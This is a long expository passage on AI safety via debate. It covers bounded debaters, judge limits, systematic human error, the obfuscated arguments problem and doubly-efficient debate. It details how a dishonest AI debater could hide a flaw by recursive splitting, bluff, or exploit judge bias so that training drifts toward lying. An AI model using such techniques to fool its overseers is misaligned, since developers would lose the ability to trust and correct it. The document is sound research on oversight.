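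An efficient debater can beat an unlimited liar if the program in dispute runs for only a million steps. The honest debater runs the program once and records every state. As Alice, it can then supply any midpoint, and as Bob, it can look up which half of a false account contains an error. The liar's extra computation doesn't help, because a deterministic program has only one correct sequence of states. The judge checks one step instead of a million, although the debaters could already compute the answer themselves.

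### Why equal limits do not restore the theorem

Self-play makes the debaters equally strong, which Irving and colleagues wanted because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. But equal strength does not guarantee that the result for two unlimited debaters also holds for two debaters with a trillion steps each.

They don't cancel out in general. Suppose Alice can use only the strategies in a set $\mathcal{A}'$ and Bob only those in $\mathcal{B}'$. Alice can then secure

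$$v' = \max_{A\in\mathcal{A}'}\;\min_{B\in\mathcal{B}'} u(A,B).$$

Removing some of Alice's strategies can only lower this number, and removing some of Bob's can only raise it. Removing strategies from both can raise or lower it. The best remaining strategy may be one that would have lost the original game.

The program with $2^{100}$ steps shows how this can happen. Let each debater run at most a trillion steps, and suppose Alice knows the true final state because she found it in a reliable table. She cannot compute the midpoint state, so she has to make one up. It will almost certainly be wrong, which makes the first half of her account false. Bob doesn't know the true midpoint state either, but he can win by disputing the first half, then the first half of that, and so on until the remaining stretch is short enough for him to run and find the error.

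Bob can use the same strategy if Alice lies about the final state. He wins whether her claim is true or false, so the judge can't infer from the verdict which it is. With unlimited computation, a truthful Alice would have won every time.

Equal limits on computation can also favour the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a false argument about the factors of a large number whose flaw neither debater can find.

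Irving and colleagues used Nash equilibria partly because limited capacity acts like hidden information, as the program debate shows. Its rules hide nothing from Bob, and the program and its starting state determine every later state. But any state he cannot compute is effectively hidden from him, like a face-down card. Good play in card games with hidden cards includes bluffing, and limited debaters may likewise do best by making claims they cannot support.

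As a remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". Bob could then see that Alice had made up her midpoint, but the judge sees only the debate, so Bob would still need an argument the judge could follow.

### What the 2018 paper conceded

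Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and they note in their closing list of future work that its agents have unlimited computation and its judges are "limited but free of error". They also discuss many ways a real debate could fail.

The halving argument needs a deterministic program. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, such as a gust in a weather model, Alice can choose the noise to suit herself. She could pick gusts that are each plausible but together produce a storm that would almost never happen. The judge could prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, and the theorem would then apply again. But the debaters would have to predict the exact outcome for those numbers, and Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably could not learn to do this, especially when the simulated process is chaotic.

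Another concern is that debaters may play only close to optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, though they call this hope far from a solid argument. They also warn that debating may take more model capacity than knowing the answer, which would leave systems trained by debate weaker than others.

Irving and colleagues raise several worries about human judges. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion (*belief bias*). Since a debate follows only one line of argument, it may also rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Or the dispute may depend on a lemma on page 1,729 of a proof full of terms the judge has never seen. A judge might be able to check that one statement follows from three others without understanding any of them, but they expect readers to be uneasy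 about relying on this. In a debate of 100 statements, a person might be able to follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge if the statements are of polynomial size, but real people may make more mistakes when they see so little at once.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, the models' capacity becomes the main limit. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

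"AI safety via debate" proposes that debaters be able to admit ignorance when a question is too hard. The judge should reward a debater for saying "I don't know" only if the debater can defend it. For example, Alice might say that a certain game cannot be decided within 100 moves. The debaters then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob hasn't won by the end, her claim stands. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice if Alice answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show it.

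### What polynomial-time debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano, who ran debates between people after the 2018 paper, never expected debaters to have unlimited computation. They hoped that a trained model would represent problems compactly, so that it could solve problems whose full solution in human terms would be exponentially long. In a debate, the model would unpack only the parts that the judge needed. They later concluded that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater is bounded, they write, people can essentially trust only conclusions that someone with that debater's resources could verify, so debaters in P allow people to trust only conclusions in MA.

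MA (Merlin–Arthur) is NP with a checker, Arthur, who can toss coins. Merlin, who has unlimited computation, sends only one message, a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. The permitted chances of error are the same as for the interactive proofs described earlier. MA lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which corresponds to debates with one turn for each side, while PSPACE allows polynomially many turns.

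The reasoning behind the estimate appears in the comments on *Debate update*. A reader proposed that each debater write out a complete argument at the start, in language the judge understands, so that the opponent can quote any unsupported passage. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Polynomial-time debaters can write only polynomially many words, so the judge has a proof of polynomial length to check, as Arthur does.

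The estimate is informal, and Barnes and Christiano do not prove that every protocol for bounded debaters has this limit. It may also overstate what these debaters can do, because MA requires only that a convincing proof exist, and a polynomial-time debater may be unable to find it.

They consider the restriction serious in practice because people know many things they cannot prove step by step. An experienced physicist may be rightly 90% confident of an answer because the problem resembles hundreds of others. Writing out an argument that justifies the same confidence, with every step clear to a layperson, may take far too long. A trained model may also have learned such patterns from its data, so it could produce the right answer but have no argument short enough to give the judge.

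### When the judge runs out of time

Limits on the judge can produce wrong answers even if both debaters are perfect. Kovařík and Carey show this with a model they call *feature debate*. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function $f$ of these features, and its correct answer is the value of $f$, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They announce their answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time, then take turns revealing features, one each per round for $N$ rounds. They cannot lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.

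The judge starts with the correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The judge does not allow for the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is $\hat f$, the first debater receives

$$u_1 = |\hat f-a_2|-|\hat f-a_1|,$$

and the second receives $-u_1$. Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the opponent to the judge's estimate, whether or not that estimate is close to the truth.

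If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, every optimal answer is correct, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. With one more relevant feature, the error can reach 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some functions it averages 1/2.

Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when all ten of its bolts are sound, and all ten are. The judge initially gives each bolt an even chance of being cracked. In a five-round debate, one debater reveals five sound bolts, and the other uses its five turns to state irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. Five bolts remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that the bridge is safe at $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Both debaters know the bridge is safe, but their best answer is 3%, even though neither has said anything false and the judge has calculated correctly.

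Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a more complicated argument than the other. They also describe debates that stay unstable to the end. If the question is whether the number of cracked bolts is odd or even, the judge stays 50% confident in either answer until seeing the last bolt. If the judge expects nearly all bolts to be sound, each cracked one reverses a confident verdict. A debater can also stall by mentioning an unlikely problem, so that the other has to spend a turn on an equally unlikely fact that solves it. If the solution takes several facts to explain, a single objection can use up several of the honest debater's turns.

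Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car might roughly be. The effects of independent arguments add up when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim. Each debater reveals the strongest arguments first, and there is a single optimal answer. The error depends on the evidence not presented before time runs out. Suppose the odds start even, so the log-odds are 0. Two arguments favour a claim, worth 2 each, and twenty oppose it, worth 0.5 each. Together they give $4-10=-6$, or a probability of about 0.25%. After two rounds the judge has heard two arguments from each side, which give $4-1=3$, and believes the claim with 95% confidence. In practice, arguments also overlap, and *automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about using AI systems for alignment research, warns that debate may fail because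 existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Short debates can also work if most features matter very little. In one variant, each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If each feature matters half as much as the one before, the error is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$, where $L$ measures how sharply $f$ can change. After 100 rounds, this bound is about $L/1000$.

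Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for failure by rerunning a debate with the speaking order reversed. If the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a small difference doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the bridge example, the judge arrives at 3% whichever debater speaks first.

Debaters in the 2018 game can make claims about many features at once, which is one of the main reasons for expecting debate to work. Kovařík and Carey's model leaves this out, because its debaters can only reveal features. With such claims, Alice could say "All ten bolts are sound" and challenge Bob to name a cracked one. If he had none to name, the debate would end in one round. Kovařík and Carey consider these high-level claims an especially promising extension. The failures in their model therefore apply most directly to debates that list evidence for and against an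 answer, and less to those that divide up a claim.

### When the judge is systematically wrong

Debate eventually narrows a claim about many things to a small question for a person, who may answer it incorrectly. If the errors are random, the judge can ask several people and take a majority vote. This doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in 2025 in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which questions they get wrong. The fraction is measured over some distribution $\mu$ that describes how often each kind of question comes up.

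Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate would consult a person on a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. He may mark only a small share of questions:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon.$$

If Alice's claim is false and would succeed only because people answer certain questions wrongly, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. He can also abuse this power against a true claim. With unbounded debaters, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that holds up even if an $\varepsilon$-fraction of the answers is wrong.

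The result relies on the same unlimited computation as the 2018 theorem. Irving is less sure what happens with limited debaters, since Bob could mark only sets of questions that have an efficient description. A full list of marked questions would also be too large to write down, but with cross-examination the judge can save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and ask it about each question separately. The judge also tries Cliff on random questions from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal before the debate began.

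The choice of $\mu$ causes a deeper difficulty. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions from the other 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in research by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can instead define $\mu$ as the questions that come up in debates between trained debaters, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions.

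A reader of the post raised the opposite problem, that Bob may have too much power. The questions relevant to a topic may make up far less than an $\varepsilon$-fraction of all questions. Bob could then mark all of them, leaving Alice no human answers to rely on, even for a true claim.

Another reader asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers to compare with. Someone suggested in reply giving a sample of questions to larger teams of experts with more time, which works only if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. That would give as much protection as the task allows, but the true rate of human error could still be higher than $\varepsilon$.

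## Obfuscated arguments and flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater who cannot compute the middle of a long program has to guess which half of a false account to dispute. A team at OpenAI met the same difficulty in debates between people about simple physics puzzles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the project's first six months, from July to December 2019. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes what followed and names the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

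### Debates between people

The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

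The team first planned to collect many verdicts from crowd workers and compare them with the verdicts of people who had read a single explanation or nothing at all, but the workers rushed. Debates still failed with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, so the team dropped the statistical comparison and looked for dishonest strategies that kept winning. Each time they found one, they changed the rules to stop it. Later they screened paid judges, who had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly. The judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

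Neither write-up gives the number of debates or the judges' success rate, so the project is evidence that certain dishonest strategies exist, but not of how often they work.

One such strategy was evading questions. In a free-text debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which questions still needed answers. Under the new rules, each debater supported its answer with a few short claims and objected to the other's claims. The debate then continued with one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

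This made ambiguity a bigger problem. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks, but the ice and its air bubble together do not. The debater could mean the ice alone when defending the first half of the sentence, and the ice and air together when defending the second. Cross-examination prevents this, because a copy of the debater has to say which meaning it intended without knowing which half is being challenged. People cannot be copied, so the rules instead used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

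A third strategy for the dishonest debater was to loop. If chance decided who chose the next claim to pursue, the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it had control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. The team made debaters lose a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points by winning, but a dishonest one has no mistake to find and only loses points.

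This last rule relies on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Barnes encountered a case where the honest debater didn't know, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But for the dishonest side she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

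The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other is unlikely to work in fields that the judge doesn't understand. In this debate, the honest debater did not know which claim to attack.

### Two arguments that look the same

Suppose Alice is dishonest and Bob is honest. According to Barnes and Christiano, Alice's argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and:

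1. A small number of false steps, perhaps only one, makes the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find a false step.
3. Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

These conditions do harm mainly because obfuscated arguments can look like honest ones. An honest debater may also need a long argument whose conclusion would fail if a few steps were false, and a dishonest opponent can then say exactly what Bob said.

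| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Wrong | Right |
| False steps | One or a few | None |
| What the opponent says | "There is a false step somewhere, but I can't find it" | The same |
| Whether the opponent is telling the truth | Yes | No |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always true | Always true |

The judge cannot solve this by shifting the burden of proof. If the judge accepts an argument unless someone points to a false step, Alice wins with her obfuscated argument. If the judge rejects an argument whenever an opponent says that it probably contains a false step, a dishonest Bob can defeat every long argument, including the honest ones.

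An honest debater could overcome this problem by showing that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. The opponent's failure to name one would then be good evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore add that the two arguments are indistinguishable only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw. That claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from experience that is hard to explain.

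"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" acknowledges that Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. It adds that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct an argument in ordinary language whose flaw neither debater can find.

### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the digit of π in position $10^{40}$ is even". She then makes two claims:

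1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together they imply $F$, so at least one must be wrong. If $A$ is true, the second claim is wrong. If $A$ is false, the first is wrong and the second counts as true, because logicians treat "if $A$ then $F$" as false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Bob knows that exactly one claim is wrong, but he would have to work out the digit to find out which.

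Alice can split her claims again. To defend $A$, she picks another unsettled statement $B$ and claims "if $B$ then $A$" and "if that is so, then $A$". When $A$ is true, both are true. When $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and $B$ determines which. She splits the claim she had paired with $A$ in the same way, using a statement $C$. She now has four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument ends in 1,024 claims, called leaves, and still only one is false. Alice never has to write out the whole argument, since the debate follows only one branch.

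A judge wouldn't accept a claim about a digit of π as a reason for an answer in physics, so in an ordinary debate Alice needs a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should be likely to be true if her answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. It should also be strong enough that, if it is false and the judge accepts it, she can use it to support her answer. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected false assumptions that make the rest of her argument easy.

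Barnes and Christiano wrote out arguments of this kind for problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaws except by checking every step. They believed they could do the same for every physics question they had studied.

The honest arguments that the researchers wrote out for comparison were also long. Two already had 20 to 30 claims when they were far from complete. In many leaves, the honest and dishonest answers hardly differed, so the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

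A dishonest debater can also hide errors in estimates. Suppose that in the earlier debate about counting primes, the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over longer ones. They know the exact total for one long range, and Alice claims eight more. She divides the excess evenly between the two halves. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so he picks one at random. Each pick excludes about half of the remaining errors. After 20 halvings, the chance that the last small range contains one of the eight errors is about 1 in 130,000.

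This problem could also arise when a model debates what it learned in training. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a model that prefers one approach to physics problems because it worked better in training. To defend this preference in a debate, the model would have to claim that the approach did well on each half of its training data, then divide each half again. But an efficient model doesn't keep a record of how each approach did on each example, so an opponent who knew the overall claim was false still wouldn't know which half to dispute.

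### Primes and factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and much of internet encryption relies on such numbers being hard to factor. Bob says the number is composite, and Alice says it is prime.

Bob can prove his answer without knowing a factor. If $N$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then dividing $a^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For $N=91$ and $a=2$, the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite. The calculation doesn't give the factors, 7 and 13. The same kind of test takes a computer a fraction of a second on a 617-digit number. Bob argues that the theorem behind his test is true and that it makes the test reliable.

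Alice chooses a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to $X$ and none between $X$ and the square root of RSA-2048. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so if both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. She chooses $X$ so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smallest prime factor is equally likely to be on either side of $X$.

Bob knows that one of her claims is false because the test shows that the number is composite. If he could reliably tell which one, he could repeat this on each smaller interval and find the factor after about 1,000 halvings, so a reliable way to win this debate would also factor RSA-2048. Alice can say that one of Bob's two steps is wrong and that she doesn't know which.

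RSA-2048 was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, but smaller challenge numbers were factored that year. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. RSA-270, which has 895 bits, was also factored. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, found on 19 September with the AI model Claude. That computation used about 30 years of processing time on graphics chips, spread over ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *Is RSA broken?* estimates that the same method would need about 35 billion times as much work to factor RSA-2048.

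Before September 2026, Alice's argument would also have worked for RSA-896. Bob can now win every time by disputing whichever interval contains the smaller factor, a 135-digit number beginning 6366. Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters can compute, so an argument that works with one pair of debaters may not work with a stronger pair.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof behind his test would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count as evidence for his argument, while his failure to find a factor would be little evidence for hers. Barnes also told Filan that the proof is fairly short. The example illustrates the problem, but the physics arguments matter more to Barnes and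 Christiano's case because no obvious feature distinguishes them from honest arguments.

### A reward gap of one in 1,024

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument that has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Checking a leaf takes a lot of work, so each debate checks only one. Bob guesses ten times which half of the remaining leaves to dispute, and the judge then decides the last leaf correctly. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

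Bob reaches the false leaf with probability $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$. If Alice had defended the correct answer with an argument that had no false leaves, she would have won every time. The *reward gap*, the difference in her expected reward between answering correctly and answering wrongly, is

$$1-\frac{1023}{1024}=\frac{1}{1024}\approx 0.001.$$

Honesty still has a higher expected reward, so it remains Alice's best strategy. But training adjusts the model according to the rewards in the debates it has actually run, not the expected rewards. If Alice lies in every debate in a batch of 100, there is a 91% chance that she wins them all and gets the same reward as she would have for telling the truth.

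Mistakes by the judge make the difference much harder to detect. If the judge gets a random 5% of leaves wrong, an honest Alice wins 95% of her debates, and a dishonest Alice wins about 94.9%. To distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), a developer would need about half a million debates with each kind of answer. The number of debates needed grows with the square of the number of leaves. Ten more halvings would take Alice only ten more short exchanges, but they would produce about a million leaves and require about a million times as many debates.

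More debates would not help if the judge's mistakes favoured one side. If a wrong answer sounded more natural, for example, honest arguments might lose one extra debate in 500. That would lower an honest Alice's expected payoff by 0.002, twice what she gains from being honest, so training would push her towards the wrong answer. A bias of this size would be hard to rule out in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where many leaves required 99% confidence.

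A harsher penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If Alice lost 1,024 points whenever the judge found a false leaf, the average gap would rise to about 1. But she would still be penalized in only one debate in 1,024, and a judge who makes mistakes would also impose the penalty on honest debaters. The point deductions that stopped looping would discourage Bob from searching. At 0.001 points per choice, he would lose 0.01 points over ten choices, about ten times what he can expect to win by guessing.

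Instead of guessing, Bob can check everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) formalizes how much work this takes. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person can judge each step only after someone expands it into 1,000 simpler ones. Writing everything out would take a million steps. A recursive debate should need about 2,000, because Alice writes the original 1,000, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one. But if exactly one of the original steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand all 1,000 himself before he can choose which to dispute, so the total is a million again.

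### Iterated amplification without a second debater

Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem in *iterated amplification*, a training method that Christiano proposed. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into subquestions and giving these to copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the person and copies together, then repeat the process with the new model. After several rounds, the model should give the answer that a large tree of people would reach if each worked on a small part of the question.

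In amplification, an obfuscated argument corresponds to a way of dividing a question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. For example, to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime, someone might ask one copy of the model whether it has a factor below $X$ and another whether it has one above. Neither copy finds a factor, so each answers "probably not", and the person concludes that the number is prime. Someone who asked about the primality test instead would have got the right answer. Barnes and Christiano argue that developers cannot always tell a good division from a bad one without writing out the whole tree of subquestions, which amplification is supposed to avoid. In debate, the opponent may at least know that the final answer is wrong, even if it cannot show why.

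### Whether a judge could recognise the problem

The defence in the RSA-2048 example suggests that the judge could stop trusting any argument whose flaws would be hard to find. The debaters could then argue about whether a given argument is of this kind. A reader of *Debate update* proposed such a debate, and Barnes and Christiano agreed that it was the obvious next step.

They doubted that it would be enough. An expert may suspect an argument only because of experience with similar problems, and that suspicion is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that she might distrust a convoluted argument about mechanics because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics, which she doesn't know well, she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable. A judge who distrusted every long argument would also reject honest ones.

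*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a test that relies less on intuition. Bob may challenge Alice to solve a problem that is related to her subclaims and has a solution he secretly planted. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two large primes, give her the product and ask which of two intervals contains a factor. He can check her answer because he chose the primes. If she can't do better than chance, the judge learns that neither debater can be expected to find factors, so the lack of a known factor is no evidence for her claim. The test works in some cases but fails in others. In the iceberg debate, for instance, it is unclear what a related problem with a planted solution would be.

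More optimistically, obfuscation may work only in special circumstances that a protocol could detect. Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves and ensure that Bob cannot work out where to look with any feasible amount of computation. Factoring is well suited to this because, until someone finds the factor, years of work may leave every interval looking about as likely to contain it as before.

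In many tasks, a little more computation can expose a flaw. If Alice claims to have found the cheapest delivery route, for example, a little more searching will often turn up a cheaper one. Developers could therefore give Bob extra computation and see whether he starts to win, although doubling his computation would make no difference for RSA-2048. If flaws go abruptly from impossible to easy to find only in problems with a recognisable mathematical structure, a judge could treat those problems with caution and trust debate on the rest, but nobody has proved that this is the case. Researchers could investigate by trying to build an obfuscated argument against the primality test and seeing what obstacles they meet.

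The physics debates are the main evidence against this optimistic view, but they are weak evidence. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can build these arguments at will. The team wrote several, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could become good at writing them. They also didn't systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws, so a better physicist might have found some of them quickly. On the other hand, Barnes and Christiano suspect that the strategy may not come naturally to people. A model trained on millions of debates would get far more practice at it than their contractors did.

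### Arguments that fail only with many flaws

The calculation with 1,024 leaves assumed that a single false leaf makes the argument fail, as it does for a claim such as "all 1,024 welds on this ship are sound". Other claims can survive many false leaves. Suppose the claim is "at least 60% of these 1,024 patients recovered" and the records list 717 recoveries, or about 70%. At least 103 entries would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. A random check would then find a false entry about 10% of the time, and the reward gap would be about 0.1 instead of 0.001. With a judge who gets 5% of leaves wrong, a developer would need fewer than 100 debates of each kind to detect the difference.

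Barnes and Christiano accept this exception. They think people can trust the result of a debate if the argument is robust in this sense, or if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw. But they believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. A plan with 1,024 steps may fail because of one bad step, and it may be impossible to rewrite the plan to tolerate 100 bad steps. Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims instead of looking for the false one, also relies on a form of robustness.

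Barnes and Christiano point out that small arguments may not need recursion, because each debater can write out its whole argument and a model that imitates the judge can check it. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice also writes out every step, but a person needs to judge only the step that Bob disputes.

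## Debates that an efficient honest debater can win

Alice can hide a flaw in an argument too large for Bob to search. She loses this advantage if she must write out the whole argument and Bob has time to check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea in *doubly-efficient debate*, which they proposed in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

One motivating example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but a developer can't pay experts to read a whole contract for every training label. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws containing a few phrases that gave him great power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice.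 A second drafter with equal legal skill might have pointed to those phrases, and the legislators would then have needed to read only a few lines.

### Three costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as an honest strategy for each debater and a procedure for the judge. The debaters and the judge can all consult the human-judgement oracle. A developer answers the judge's queries by asking real people, whereas a debater predicts what people would say and may then lie about the prediction. Only the judge's queries count towards the amount of human input the protocol requires.

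The definition keeps track of three quantities:

- $P_{\text{time}}$, the number of steps an honest debater needs;
- $V_{\text{time}}$, the number of steps the judge needs;
- $q$, the number of questions the judge puts to people.

Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The protocol has completeness $c$ and soundness $s$, with $c>\tfrac12>s$, if two conditions hold. When the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does. When the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge says "yes" to at most $s$, whatever Alice does. The definition formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since the honest debater must succeed within $P_{\text{time}}$ even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation.

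A protocol is doubly efficient if $P_{\text{time}}$ is polynomial in the length of the question and the judge does far less work than the debaters. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of a single oracle query. Ideally, $q$ is constant.

After training, the 2018 plan let the developer stop each debate once the first debater had answered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have the two models keep debating every user's question, without any people, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

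### One step in a million

The simplest version assumes that everyone would give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a program for checking a contract takes a million steps. Most of them are routine, such as looking up where the contract defines a term. Others ask a person something like "Does this clause cover subcontractors?" Alice claims that the program's final output is "yes". The debate has four steps:

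1. Alice writes out the result of all million steps, including her predictions of the human answers.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads that step and those results and checks the step, asking a person if necessary.
4. Alice wins if the step is correct. Otherwise Bob wins.

The honest debater only has to run the program once, and wins for the same reason as in the debate where Alice wrote out every gate of a circuit. If Alice is honest, she writes down the results of her run, and if Bob is honest, he compares her transcript with his own and points out the first difference.

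For any problem that a program solves in $T$ steps with oracle queries of length $l$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol has costs

$$P_{\text{time}}=O(T\log T),\qquad V_{\text{time}}=O(l\log T),\qquad q=O(1),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out fixed multiples. The honest debater wins every time, and the judge asks at most one human question. The factor $\log T$, about 20 for a million steps, is the cost of keeping track of positions in the transcript.

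They also prove a version that uses halving, in which the judge reads $O(S\log T)$ bits for a program with $S$ bits of memory. With a million bits of memory and a million steps, that is about 20 million bits. If the longest human question has 10,000 bits, or about 200 words, the judge in the written-out version handles only about 200,000 bits, because it reads only selected parts of the transcript.

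### Forerunners in delegated computing

The name comes from *doubly-efficient interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed for customers who hand a computation to a server they don't trust. The server does the computation and proves the result to the customer, who can check the proof in much less time. In the best such proof for programs with limited memory, the customer's time grows with $S^2$, compared with $S$ in a debate by halving. That proof also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work when the program consults a black box such as human judgement.

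Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) is closer to debate. The customer gives the same computation to two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest, and acts as referee when they disagree. One of the paper's protocols is practical with real cloud servers. Another, for a class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly, takes a single round and is secure even against servers with unlimited computation. The one-round protocols then known for a single server were secure only against servers with limited computation.

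According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), protocols with a referee are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server. One of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocols is now used commercially in an application where the servers compete and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful. This is encouraging for debate, but the referee in such a protocol checks a step of a computer program, which has a definite right answer, while doubly-efficient debate must also handle questions on which people disagree.

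### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model disagreement by treating each human answer as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so two honest runs of the same program can produce different transcripts. If Alice could choose the answers, she could pick a plausible one at every step and still steer the program to the output she wanted. A second protocol requires her to state probabilities instead of choosing the answers.

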